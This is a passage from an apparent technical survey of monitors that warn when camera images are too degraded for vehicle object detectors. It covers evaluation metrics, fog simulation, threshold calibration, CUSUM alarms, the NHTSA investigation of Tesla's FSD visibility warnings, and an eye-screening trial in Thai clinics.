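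Real driving images gave smaller gains. In BDD100K, daytime rain, snow and cloud barely changed how YOLOv10-Nano detects vehicles, while night changed it a lot. The dataset had too few foggy images to draw a conclusion about fog. The test conditions were therefore based on time of day and type of road, which also differ in content, such as the size and number of vehicles. DOBI reduced the curve error for vehicles from 0.068 to 0.031, but a monitor that used only image brightness reached 0.037. The resulting thresholds raised F1 by 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people.

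### What detector knowledge buys and costs

A monitor trained on the detector's errors is more relevant to the task because it can flag errors even on sharp, ordinary images. The AUROC of 0.929 on COCO shows that such errors are predictable, at least when the monitor has trained on similar images and may be benefiting from crowded scenes.

The evidence that these monitors work in new conditions is much weaker. Simulated fog reduced the precision of Rahman and colleagues' alarms, unusual images removed most of the benefit Zimmermann and colleagues found, and DOBI failed on glass blur when trained without it. A monitor fitted without examples of failures has its main advantage in these situations.

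To label a detector's failures, developers can reuse the annotations they already have for testing. But they must keep those images out of the detector's training data, where the images could have improved the detector. A good detector also makes few errors for a monitor to learn from. If a detector made errors on only 1% of frames, the 1,500 KITTI images would contain just 15 examples. Developers can produce more failures by degrading images, but only of the kinds they think of.

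Every update of the detector then requires retraining the monitor on new error records. The annotations stay the same, so most of the work is computation, but developers can't assume that the retrained monitor will behave like the old one. Becker, Weiss and Hübner repeated their procedure for two larger detectors, YOLOv10-m and YOLO11-m. DOBI again predicted the curves far better than the average curve did. On heavily pixelated images, however, the monitor for YOLO11-m set the confidence threshold to zero more than 99% of the time, and the detector falsely detected about 1.8 people per image.

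## How monitors are tested and scored

Researchers tested the monitors described so far on different images, with different error measures and different definitions of a bad input. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 in one experiment may therefore be less useful than a monitor with an AUROC of 0.80 in another.

### What AUROC averages away

AUROC weights all false alarm rates from 0 to 100% equally, so rates below 5%, which matter most to an operator, can contribute at most 0.05 to the score.

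A monitor with a poor AUROC can therefore still be of some use at a strict threshold. One set of flows that Becker and colleagues fitted to early ResNet layers has an AUROC of 50.2 at severity 2, the same as guessing. But at a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, it detects 22% of the degraded ones, while guessing would detect 5%. This is probably because some corruptions, such as noise, raise the score far above that of clean images, while others, such as blur, lower it, and the two effects cancel in the average.

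An AUROC below 0.5, such as the 0.315 for one DETR model's box determinant, means the score ranks reliable and unreliable inputs in the wrong order more often than the right one. Reversing the score wouldn't help if it usually ranks them correctly for noise but incorrectly for blur.

If the clean images stay the same, the AUROC for a mixture of corruptions equals the average of the AUROCs for the separate corruptions, weighted by their shares of the mixture. For example, a score with an AUROC of 0.9 for noise and 0.1 for blur has an AUROC of 0.5 on an equal mixture. For the degradation manifold at severity 3, the AUROCs for the 19 separate ImageNet-C corruptions average 96.4, but the AUROC for the mixture is 89.8. Becker and colleagues assigned corruptions to images in rotation, which should give roughly equal shares and a mixture AUROC close to the average. They don't explain the gap, but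 the two tests may differ in some other way.

### Two error rates called FPR95

Suppose that a monitor gives the following scores to 20 clean and 20 degraded images.

| Score | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 16 |

Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of clean images, which here means 19 of the 20. At a threshold of 0.4, the monitor does this but also accepts four degraded images, so FPR95 is 20%. Becker and colleagues treat degraded images as the positive class, so the monitor must catch 19 of the 20 degraded images. This requires lowering the threshold to about 0.15, where the monitor also flags ten clean images, so FPR95 is 50%. The AUROC is 0.875 under both conventions.

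The choice of which error rate to fix can also change which monitor looks better. At severity 1, when monitors may flag 5% of clean images, the degradation manifold on YOLOv10-m misses 26% of degraded images and the version on RT-DETR misses 30%. When they must catch 95% of degraded images, the RT-DETR version does better, flagging 48% of clean images compared with 57% for the YOLOv10-m version.

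The first rule is closer to what a developer can do in practice, because it requires only clean images. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of degraded images requires a representative collection of them. The second rule also produces a different threshold for each severity level, but a car would have to use one threshold for all levels.

### Rare degradation and false alarms

A monitor that works well on a test with equal numbers of clean and degraded frames can produce mostly false alarms on the road. If 1% of 10,000 frames are degraded, a monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

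| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean frames | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or 16%. In general, if π is the share of degraded frames, r the share of these that the monitor catches and f the share of clean frames that it flags, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the same r and f, precision is 95% if 50% of frames are degraded, 68% if 10% are, and 2% if 0.1% are. If 1% of frames are degraded, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% to just under 1% of clean frames, without losing any correct alarms, to make half of the alarms correct.

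AUROC stays the same in all these cases because it doesn't depend on how common degradation is. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does, so *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, reports both. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, points out that a random score has an AUPR equal to the share of bad inputs in the test. An AUPR of 0.8 is therefore excellent if 1% of the test inputs are bad and no better than chance if 80% are. Ferreira and colleagues recommend AUPR over AUROC when the two classes differ greatly in size, but this helps only if the test has about the same share of bad inputs as real driving.

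False alarms per hour are easier to interpret. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) reports them for monitors that flag unusual events in surveillance video, such as a bicycle on a footpath, by measuring how far a frame's embedding lies from those of normal frames. With the threshold low enough to catch 90% of the unusual frames, the median was 31,931 false alarms per hour at ten frames per second. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so about 89% of normal frames were flagged, compared with 90% for a monitor that caught as many unusual frames by flagging at random.

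The median was 26,406 even when the reference and test images came from the same dataset, where the average AUROC was 0.704. These figures don't predict how a fog monitor would perform, because unusual events differ from fog, but they show how little an AUROC of 0.7 can help when an operator wants to catch nearly everything. A count of frames overstates the number of interruptions, however, because a driver would experience a run of flagged frames as one alarm.

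### Recognising the camera or the city

If normal and abnormal test images come from different datasets, a monitor can tell them apart by the camera, the streets or the image format. Suppose a new camera adds 0.5 to every warning score and fog adds 0.1. A test that compares clear images from the old camera with foggy images from the new one would give nearly perfect results, mostly because of the camera. The monitor would also flag every clear image from the new camera.

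This may explain some of the best results for general-purpose encoders. When Keser and colleagues used Cityscapes as the normal data and another dataset as the abnormal data, most of their best encoders had an FPR95 at or near zero. Keser and colleagues expected this because the other datasets contained both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions. But the cameras and places also differed, and the test can't show how much each difference contributed.

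Rashidi removed this advantage by taking normal and unusual test frames from the same dataset, then replaced the reference images with normal frames from a different one. The average AUROC across four datasets and four encoders fell from 0.704 to 0.499. DINOv2 had the best single result, 0.901 on one walkway dataset, but scored 0.350 on footage from a university campus with the same reference images. Using a Mahalanobis distance instead of the nearest-neighbour distance on three of the datasets hardly changed the results. Rashidi concludes that the embedding "has learned the camera, not the concept of anomaly". In degradation tests, differences between cameras could similarly hide the smaller effect of mild blur or haze.

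Keser and colleagues used ACDC's clear images in both their reference and normal data, which helps control for the camera. The control may be incomplete, because they describe these images as "part of" both sets. If the rest came from Cityscapes, some normal images still differed from the bad-weather images in camera and location.

Evaluators can check for such a confound. *OOD-RL-Bench* takes runs in which nothing went wrong, labels the later part of each as abnormal anyway, and computes the AUROC. A result far from 0.5 shows that the score changes with time even without a disturbance. For a driving monitor, an evaluator could label one of two clear recordings as "degraded". If the monitor separates them, some of its success on a foggy recording may come from differences unrelated to fog.

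Wrong labels in the test data can also make scores inaccurate. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, describes two kinds of contamination in earlier OOD benchmarks. Some "new" classes overlap with known ones, such as hayfield and hay, and some images of a new class also contain a known object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. In degradation tests, the "clean" set can contain blurred or noisy photographs. When a monitor correctly flags one of these photographs, the evaluator counts it as a false alarm.

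### Synthetic fog and real fog

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard optical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

t = exp(−βd)

where d is the distance and β describes the density of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, 67% of the light from a pedestrian 20 metres away gets through, but only 14% of the light from one 100 metres away. Foggy Cityscapes, the synthetic fog in Keser and colleagues' tests, uses estimated distances to reproduce this effect. ImageNet-C simply adds a random cloud pattern that covers near and far objects alike.

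Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured how closely results on ImageNet-C's corruptions match results in real conditions. They tested semantic segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes, on the corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC's real images. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of mIoU values. A value near 1 means that networks that do well on the synthetic images also do well on the real ones.

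| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, but not for every condition. Synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog (the square of a 0.35 correlation), and synthetic frost is a better guide. The low value for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images brighter.

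These correlations are for segmentation networks, and monitors may behave differently. Keser and colleagues' results for eight encoders with a flow allow a rough comparison. The encoders' miss rates on dense synthetic fog and on ACDC fog correlate at about 0.82, while the correlation for rain is 0.45. Without the two DINOv2 encoders, which do badly on both kinds of fog, the fog correlation falls to 0.60. Distance-based synthetic fog therefore seems a reasonable guide to which encoder is better, though eight encoders are too few for a firm conclusion. It predicts the actual miss rate poorly. One DINO encoder, ViT-B/8, misses 9% of the densely fogged synthetic images and 35% of the real foggy ones.

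A second problem is that a monitor's score can be higher when the test corruptions resemble those in its training data. At the mildest level, the degradation manifold's AUROCs average 99.9 for the five ImageNet-C corruptions with a direct counterpart in its training, and 81.0 for fog, frost, snow and spatter, which have none. Part of this gap may be because the mildest levels of snow and spatter change the image less. Retraining the monitor without any blur and then testing it on blur would show how much training on similar corruptions raises the score.

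### Why 10,000 frames may count as 40

Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 unrelated photographs. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent frames:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each drive, and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's errors on frames from the same drive. Suppose a test has 20 foggy drives with 500 frames each, and ρ is 0.5. The 10,000 frames then carry about as much information as 40 independent frames. If the monitor misses 10% of the frames, treating them all as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 percentage points. Using 40 as the sample size gives a more realistic interval of about ±9 points.

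*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* recommends resampling whole episodes to calculate confidence intervals, although its tables contain only single values. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, resamples the underlying tasks because several test runs are variations of the same task. Rashidi resampled single frames, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

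Dependence between frames also affects how researchers divide their data. If they assign frames to training and test sets at random, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set. A failure predictor can then score well by matching a frame to its neighbour, without learning anything that applies to another road. Keeping all frames from each drive in the same set prevents this.

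In synthetic tests, every degraded image is a copy of a clean one. This pairing is useful because both versions show the same scene. But copies of one photograph at five severity levels aren't five independent tests, so an evaluator calculating a confidence interval should resample the photograph together with all its copies.

### Where the threshold comes from

A fair test requires fixing the threshold before anyone looks at the test images. Keser and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, but they set the decision threshold using a few normal and a few OOD samples. If those samples include fog, results at that threshold don't fairly test how the monitor would handle unforeseen fog. This problem doesn't affect AUROC, which requires no threshold, or their FPR95, whose threshold depends only on normal images.

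FPR95 has a milder form of the same problem, because the evaluator sets the threshold so that exactly 95% of the test's own normal images pass. A threshold set on other normal recordings might pass 99% of these images or only 80%, and FPR95 doesn't measure this difference. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a clean run, then reports alarms on that same run. It acknowledges that this only checks the calibration and doesn't estimate the false alarm rate on new data.

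A threshold optimised for its practical effect still needs to be tested on new data. *RESCUE* selected thresholds for eight combinations of a monitor and a robot's response by minimising the cost of interventions. In five of the eight, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the held-out runs.

### Baselines from other tasks

Many OOD scores come from image classification, where the network returns one set of class scores per image. A detector returns many boxes, and a segmentation network returns class scores for every pixel, so researchers must decide how to combine these outputs. A poor choice can make the original method look worse than it is.

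The energy score in Keser and colleagues' comparison may lose evidence of the shifts when the values for all the pixels are combined into one number. It uses a segmentation network's raw class scores and has an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50 on all four tests. Entropy, which uses the same network's outputs, has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, so the outputs contain some evidence of the shifts.

A fairer baseline uses the same information as the new method. Becker and colleagues trained a classifier on the same detector features as the manifold to estimate how strongly an image was degraded. The classifier reached an AUROC of 84.9 at severity 1 and 89.5 at severity 5, compared with 88.6 and 97.1 for the manifold. The comparison is still inexact, because the classifier was trained on single degradations and the manifold on sequences of them.

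*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises the usual detector benchmark for unfamiliar objects because it evaluates only the boxes that a detector returns. If the detector misses an unfamiliar object completely, there is no box to evaluate, so the miss is not penalised. A monitor could therefore score well on a test that leaves out the most dangerous errors.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of accepted frames on which the detector makes an error, against coverage, the share of all frames that the monitor accepts. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the frames by warning score and calculates the risk when only the lowest-scoring frame is accepted, then the lowest two, and so on.

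Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in three of ten frames, and two monitors rank all ten from least to most suspect. An image-quality monitor ranks the three frames second, ninth and tenth. The frame ranked second shows a half-hidden pedestrian in clear air, and the other two are foggy. A confidence-based monitor ranks the three frames sixth, seventh and eighth, and ranks two harmless frames with low-confidence boxes ninth and tenth.

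| Frames accepted | Coverage | Risk, image-quality monitor | Risk, confidence monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Both monitors predict errors with an AUROC of 0.71, but they suit different uses. If the system can work without the camera half of the time, the confidence monitor removes every miss. If the system must accept 80% of frames, the image-quality monitor is much better, and the confidence monitor is worse than having no monitor. Rejecting frames at random would leave the risk at 30% on average. A perfect monitor would keep the risk at zero up to 70% coverage.

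The filtering experiment on Indian roads provides four points on a similar curve, with segmentation accuracy in place of risk. When Keser and colleagues reduced coverage from 100% to 25%, mIoU rose by 4.7 points for the network with a ResNet-101 backbone, but mean class accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Mean class accuracy is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. For each class, it penalizes only the pixels that the network misses, while IoU also penalizes pixels that the network wrongly assigns to that class. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fewer false labels. A monitor intended to prevent missed pedestrians would need to improve class accuracy too.

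### Missed objects among accepted frames

For object detection, an evaluator can define risk as the share of objects the detector misses in accepted frames. Zimmermann and colleagues used the equivalent measure, recall among accepted images, for people in COCO photographs. This measure distinguishes a crowded frame with one missed person from a frame in which the detector misses the only person.

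Counting missed objects per frame can be misleading. Suppose a monitor accepts 100 quiet frames with 10 pedestrians, of whom the detector misses one, and rejects 100 busy frames with 190, of whom the detector misses ten. Missed pedestrians fall from 5.5 per 100 frames to one per 100 accepted frames, which looks like a large improvement. But recall is 94.5% over all frames and only 90% in the accepted ones, because the monitor rejected the busy frames, where the detector was more reliable.

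Recall should also be reported with coverage, because a monitor can reach high recall by accepting only the easiest images. Empty frames need separate treatment, because accepting an image of a foggy, empty road doesn't affect recall.

### Correlation with lost mAP

Becker and colleagues tested whether their monitor detects the degradations that harm a detector most. For 24 degradations, each at five levels, they calculated the monitor's AUROC and the percentage by which the degradation reduced YOLOv10-m's mAP. They then measured the correlation between these two values across the 120 cases.

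The rank correlation between AUROC and mAP loss was 0.846, so degradations that were easier to detect usually caused larger losses. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, was 0.405. It was lower partly because AUROC can't exceed 1. Suppose three degradations have AUROCs of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and reduce mAP by 5%, 20% and 60%. AUROC and mAP loss rank them in the same order, but the degradations that cause losses of 20% and 60% differ by only 0.009 in AUROC.

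The result is limited evidence that a warning predicts failure. Raising the severity usually increases both values, which creates a correlation even if the monitor can't identify the more harmful of two degradations at the same level. Comparing degradations within each level would remove this effect. The test also used the kinds of degradation the monitor was trained on. The 120 pairs aren't independent, because each degradation appears at five levels, so the reported p-values overstate the certainty.

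A more direct test would compare each image's score with the number of objects the detector found in the clean version but missed in the degraded one.

### From detection to benefit

A monitor can predict failures and still not help the system. *RESCUE* compared several monitors for robots that handle objects, using three versions of AUROC, another detection measure and a timing measure. The monitors passed in 61 of 75 comparisons on these measures. *RESCUE* then tested whether acting on the alarms gave better results than never intervening, and no monitor passed in any of 15 comparisons. Monitors did better than random alarms raised at the same frequency in only five of 15. These robots differ from cars, but tests of driving monitors could easily include the same comparisons with never intervening and with random alarms.

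The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes similar measures for a complete system: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains and how much the monitor reduces availability. In a simulator, evaluators can run the same scenario with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. The survey also cites an experiment in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Simulators differ from reality, however, so they can't replace recordings of real weather.

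### A test that could separate the claims

A decisive test would record the same roads with the same camera in clear air and in real fog, with and without pedestrians. The recordings would include frames like A, B and C, and a fourth kind showing an empty road in fog. Evaluators would need to know where the pedestrians were even when the camera couldn't show them, for example by placing dummies at measured positions. They would run every monitor on the same frames and use at least two detectors with different weaknesses.

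Evaluators would set thresholds on separate clear drives and keep them fixed. They would then report the actual false alarm rate on new clear drives, the miss rate for each condition, and risk-coverage curves based on missed pedestrians. The table lists comparisons that could settle the main disagreements.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Output signals can't separate a clear, empty road from fog in which the detector finds nothing | Discarded candidates against embeddings, on frames with an empty output | The candidates' scores separate the frames equally well |
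| A general-purpose encoder is enough to detect degradation | CLIP and Grounding DINO against the degradation manifold, BRISQUE and a clean-or-degraded classifier, in real weather | A trained monitor misses far fewer degraded frames at the same false alarm rate |
| A degradation warning reduces missed objects | Degradation score against the detector's confidence, at equal coverage | Accepted frames contain fewer misses when confidence makes the choice |
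| Failure predictors work in new conditions | A predictor trained without fog against a monitor fitted to clean images, in real fog | The predictor removes no more misses |

The number of separate scenes would limit such a test more than the number of frames. To distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 5% at the usual significance level and statistical power, evaluators would need roughly 430 independent foggy scenes for each monitor. They would probably need fewer if they tested both monitors on the same scenes, but still far more than the 40 scenes from 20 long drives in the earlier example.

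## Turning a score into a timely warning

A risk-coverage curve describes how well a monitor sorts the frames of a completed drive. During the drive, the car receives one frame at a time, so engineers must decide beforehand which score triggers an alarm, how long to wait for confirmation and what the car does next.

### Setting the threshold on clean images

Engineers can choose a false alarm rate and set the threshold τ to match it using only clean validation images. With 999 clean scores and a target of 5%, τ is the 50th highest score, because a new clean image has a 50 in 1,000 chance of scoring above it.

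That 5% is an average over all possible validation sets. For any one set of 999 independent images, the true rate usually lies between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 images and τ at the fifth highest score, it can lie between about 2% and 10%. Stricter targets need more images, because at a target of 0.1%, only one of the 999 images determines τ.

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable overall can also be too high in particular conditions. Suppose 10% of clean frames show tunnels, and all the clean frames that score above τ are among them. An overall rate of 5% then means that the monitor flags half of the clean tunnel frames. Separate thresholds for tunnels, night and daylight would avoid this, provided the car can detect which of these conditions it is in.

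A new camera can change the scores of clean images. Suppose clean scores from the original camera follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so that a 5% false-alarm rate puts τ at 0.133. A replacement with a slightly softer lens raises the mean to 0.12, and the same τ now flags 26% of clean frames. A sharper replacement that lowers the mean to 0.08 cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but lightly degraded frames may then fall below τ as well.

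Recalibration means scoring clean images from the new camera and choosing a new τ, without retraining. It corrects only the level of the scores. In Rashidi's surveillance tests, the monitor ranked frames no better than chance when its reference images came from a different dataset, and no choice of τ can fix that.

### Conformal p-values

A raw score of 0.14 means little by itself. A conformal p-value translates it into a rank among clean images:

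p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of clean calibration images. If n is 999 and 19 of the calibration scores are at least as high as the new frame's, then p = 20/1,000 = 0.02. If none of them is that high, p is 0.001, the lowest possible value with 999 images. A monitor that warns whenever p is at most 0.05 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

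The 1 in the numerator counts the new frame itself. An ordinary clean frame is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it ranks in the top 2% at most 2% of the time. The probability that the image is clean also depends on how common degradation is, so it is not the same as the p-value.

This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration frames and the new frame together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Unrelated photographs from the same camera and mix of roads roughly satisfy this assumption, but video violates it because each frame resembles the one before. A monitor with an average false alarm rate of 5% might raise no false alarms on 19 drives and then flag every frame of the twentieth, where an unusual road surface gives clean images high scores.

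### Adding up evidence over time

One mildly suspicious frame proves little, but fifty in a row are hard to dismiss. A martingale test treats the accumulation as a series of bets against the hypothesis that conditions are nominal. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each frame by a function of the p-value, such as

f(p) = 1 / (2√p)

This function averages 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it is for clean frames, so the bets have no expected gain on those frames. A frame with p = 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, p = 1 halves it, and p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three frames with p = 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 125. If successive p-values are independent, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 on a clean drive is at most 1%, however long the drive lasts.

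Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced tests of this kind in 2003. A plain version works poorly for driving because the capital shrinks during clear weather. With the function above, its logarithm falls by about 0.19 per clean frame on average. After one minute of clean frames at 10 frames a second, the capital would need about 75 frames with p = 0.01, or 7.5 seconds, to reach 100.

The usual remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly at any point in the drive, but it loses the lifetime guarantee, since a false alarm will eventually occur. With independent p-values, an alarm threshold of 36,000 guarantees an average of at least 36,000 clean frames, or one hour, before a false alarm. Seven frames with p = 0.01 are enough to reach the threshold.

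On a logarithmic scale, this reset turns the martingale into a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. CUSUM also works directly on warning scores:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + S_t − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when G_t exceeds a limit h. The constant k lies between the typical clean score and the typical degraded one, so G_t falls to zero over clean frames and rises over degraded ones. In the example below, fog begins at frame 3, k is 0.15 and h is 0.25. The last row counts consecutive frames with a score above 0.18.

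| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Consecutive flags | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at frame 7. The low score at frame 5 barely lowers its sum, but it resets the count of consecutive flags, so a rule that requires five in a row could not raise the alarm before frame 10.

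Both tests have the same problem with video, because they count near-identical frames as separate pieces of evidence. In a clear tunnel where every frame has p = 0.05, the resetting martingale would reach its limit of 36,000 after 14 frames of the same wall. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined the two tests in driving simulations. They drew several random samples from a network's compressed description of each frame, so that evidence could accumulate within a frame, and then applied CUSUM across frames.

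Engineers can also calibrate on whole drives. They run CUSUM on 99 clear drives, record the highest sum each one reaches and set the alarm threshold h to the largest. If the next clear drive is exchangeable with those 99, its chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how strongly its frames depend on one another. The drives must be similar in length, and 99 drives take far more work to collect than 99 photographs.

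### What half a second buys

The simplest way to accumulate evidence is to wait for five consecutive flagged frames. At 10 frames a second, this takes about half a second, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) travels 15 metres.

If false flags were independent and occurred on 5% of clean frames, requiring five flags in a row before raising an alarm would be well worth the delay. A monitor that alarmed on single frames would flag 1,800 of the 36,000 clean frames in an hour. The chance of five false flags in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, so a monitor that waited for five would raise a false alarm about once in 90 hours.

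Real errors come in runs, because whatever makes one clean frame look degraded usually remains in view. Suppose the same 1,800 flags arrive in 90 runs of 20 frames. Every run outlasts the half-second wait of five frames, so the driver still gets 90 false alarms an hour. Waiting for more than 20 frames would remove them all, but it would take over two seconds, during which the vehicle would travel more than 60 metres.

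The wait is also longer than half a second if the monitor misses some degraded frames. The degradation manifold misses 26% of mildly degraded COCO images at a 5% false alarm rate. If it missed video frames independently at that rate, five consecutive flags would take 13.5 frames on average, during which the vehicle would travel about 40 metres. A rule that requires five flags among the last eight frames would warn sooner.

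### Tesla's degradation warning

A key question in a US investigation of Tesla is how late such a warning can come. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, which a human driver must supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

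On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The number of vehicles rose to an estimated 3,203,754. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also redefined the problem, which is now whether the "degradation detection system" detects impaired visibility and warns the driver appropriately.

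NHTSA has counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, it found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it also recorded that in each of these crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Frame C illustrates this kind of failure, in which the system misses a vehicle and warns the driver late or not at all.

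These findings concern particular crashes, and the agency has not determined that the vehicles have a safety defect. It still calls the defect "alleged" and says the incident data "raise concerns" that both the original and the updated system fail to detect poor visibility or to warn properly.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six. Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

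Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports on a separate investigation into traffic violations. Tesla has argued in its broader defence, to regulators and courts, that it repeatedly warns drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. NHTSA is examining whether other messages undercut those warnings. It has asked Tesla to justify public statements including a company post that FSD can drive "in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

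Nobody can calculate the warning system's error rate from the nine crashes. When a warning prevents a crash, there is no crash report, so crash reports mostly contain failures. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. To estimate how often the system misses degradation, NHTSA would need to know how often drivers encountered degradation and how often the system responded to it.

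In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of this information. Its 24 requests cover monthly mileage in each driving mode and, for two updates called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, together with the classification thresholds. NHTSA also wants the delay broken down into separate intervals:

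- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

For each crash, Tesla has to supply the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a prompt alert doesn't warn the driver until the driver notices it, and the agency thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities.

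NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowdowns related to reduced visibility, and whether those changes had affected the rate of misses. On the same day, the agency closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Unexpected braking can have many causes, so the decision provides little information about false fog alarms in particular.

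Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about crash records, driver alerts and the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Digital Trends (2026) treated the investigation as open after another Tesla crash on 13 October. It appeared to remain open in early December, with no sign of a recall.

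Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it handles speed better in bad weather, which concerns how the car drives rather than how it warns the driver. The notes also describe driver monitoring that works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

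### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A system can refuse too many images, as Google's eye-screening software did in a trial at 11 clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use there and reported the results in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the software checked the photographs for damage that can lead to blindness. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs that were not clear enough, to avoid wrong diagnoses.

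In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, so pupils stayed small and parts of the image came out dark. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected photographs that they considered readable. They could retake them, but each attempt took time in a busy clinic.

Under the original protocol, patients whose images the software couldn't grade were referred to an eye specialist. For some, this meant a long journey and a day off work, with no evidence that anything was wrong with their eyes. The researchers later changed the protocol so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images with the patients' records, and a rejection no longer automatically meant a journey.

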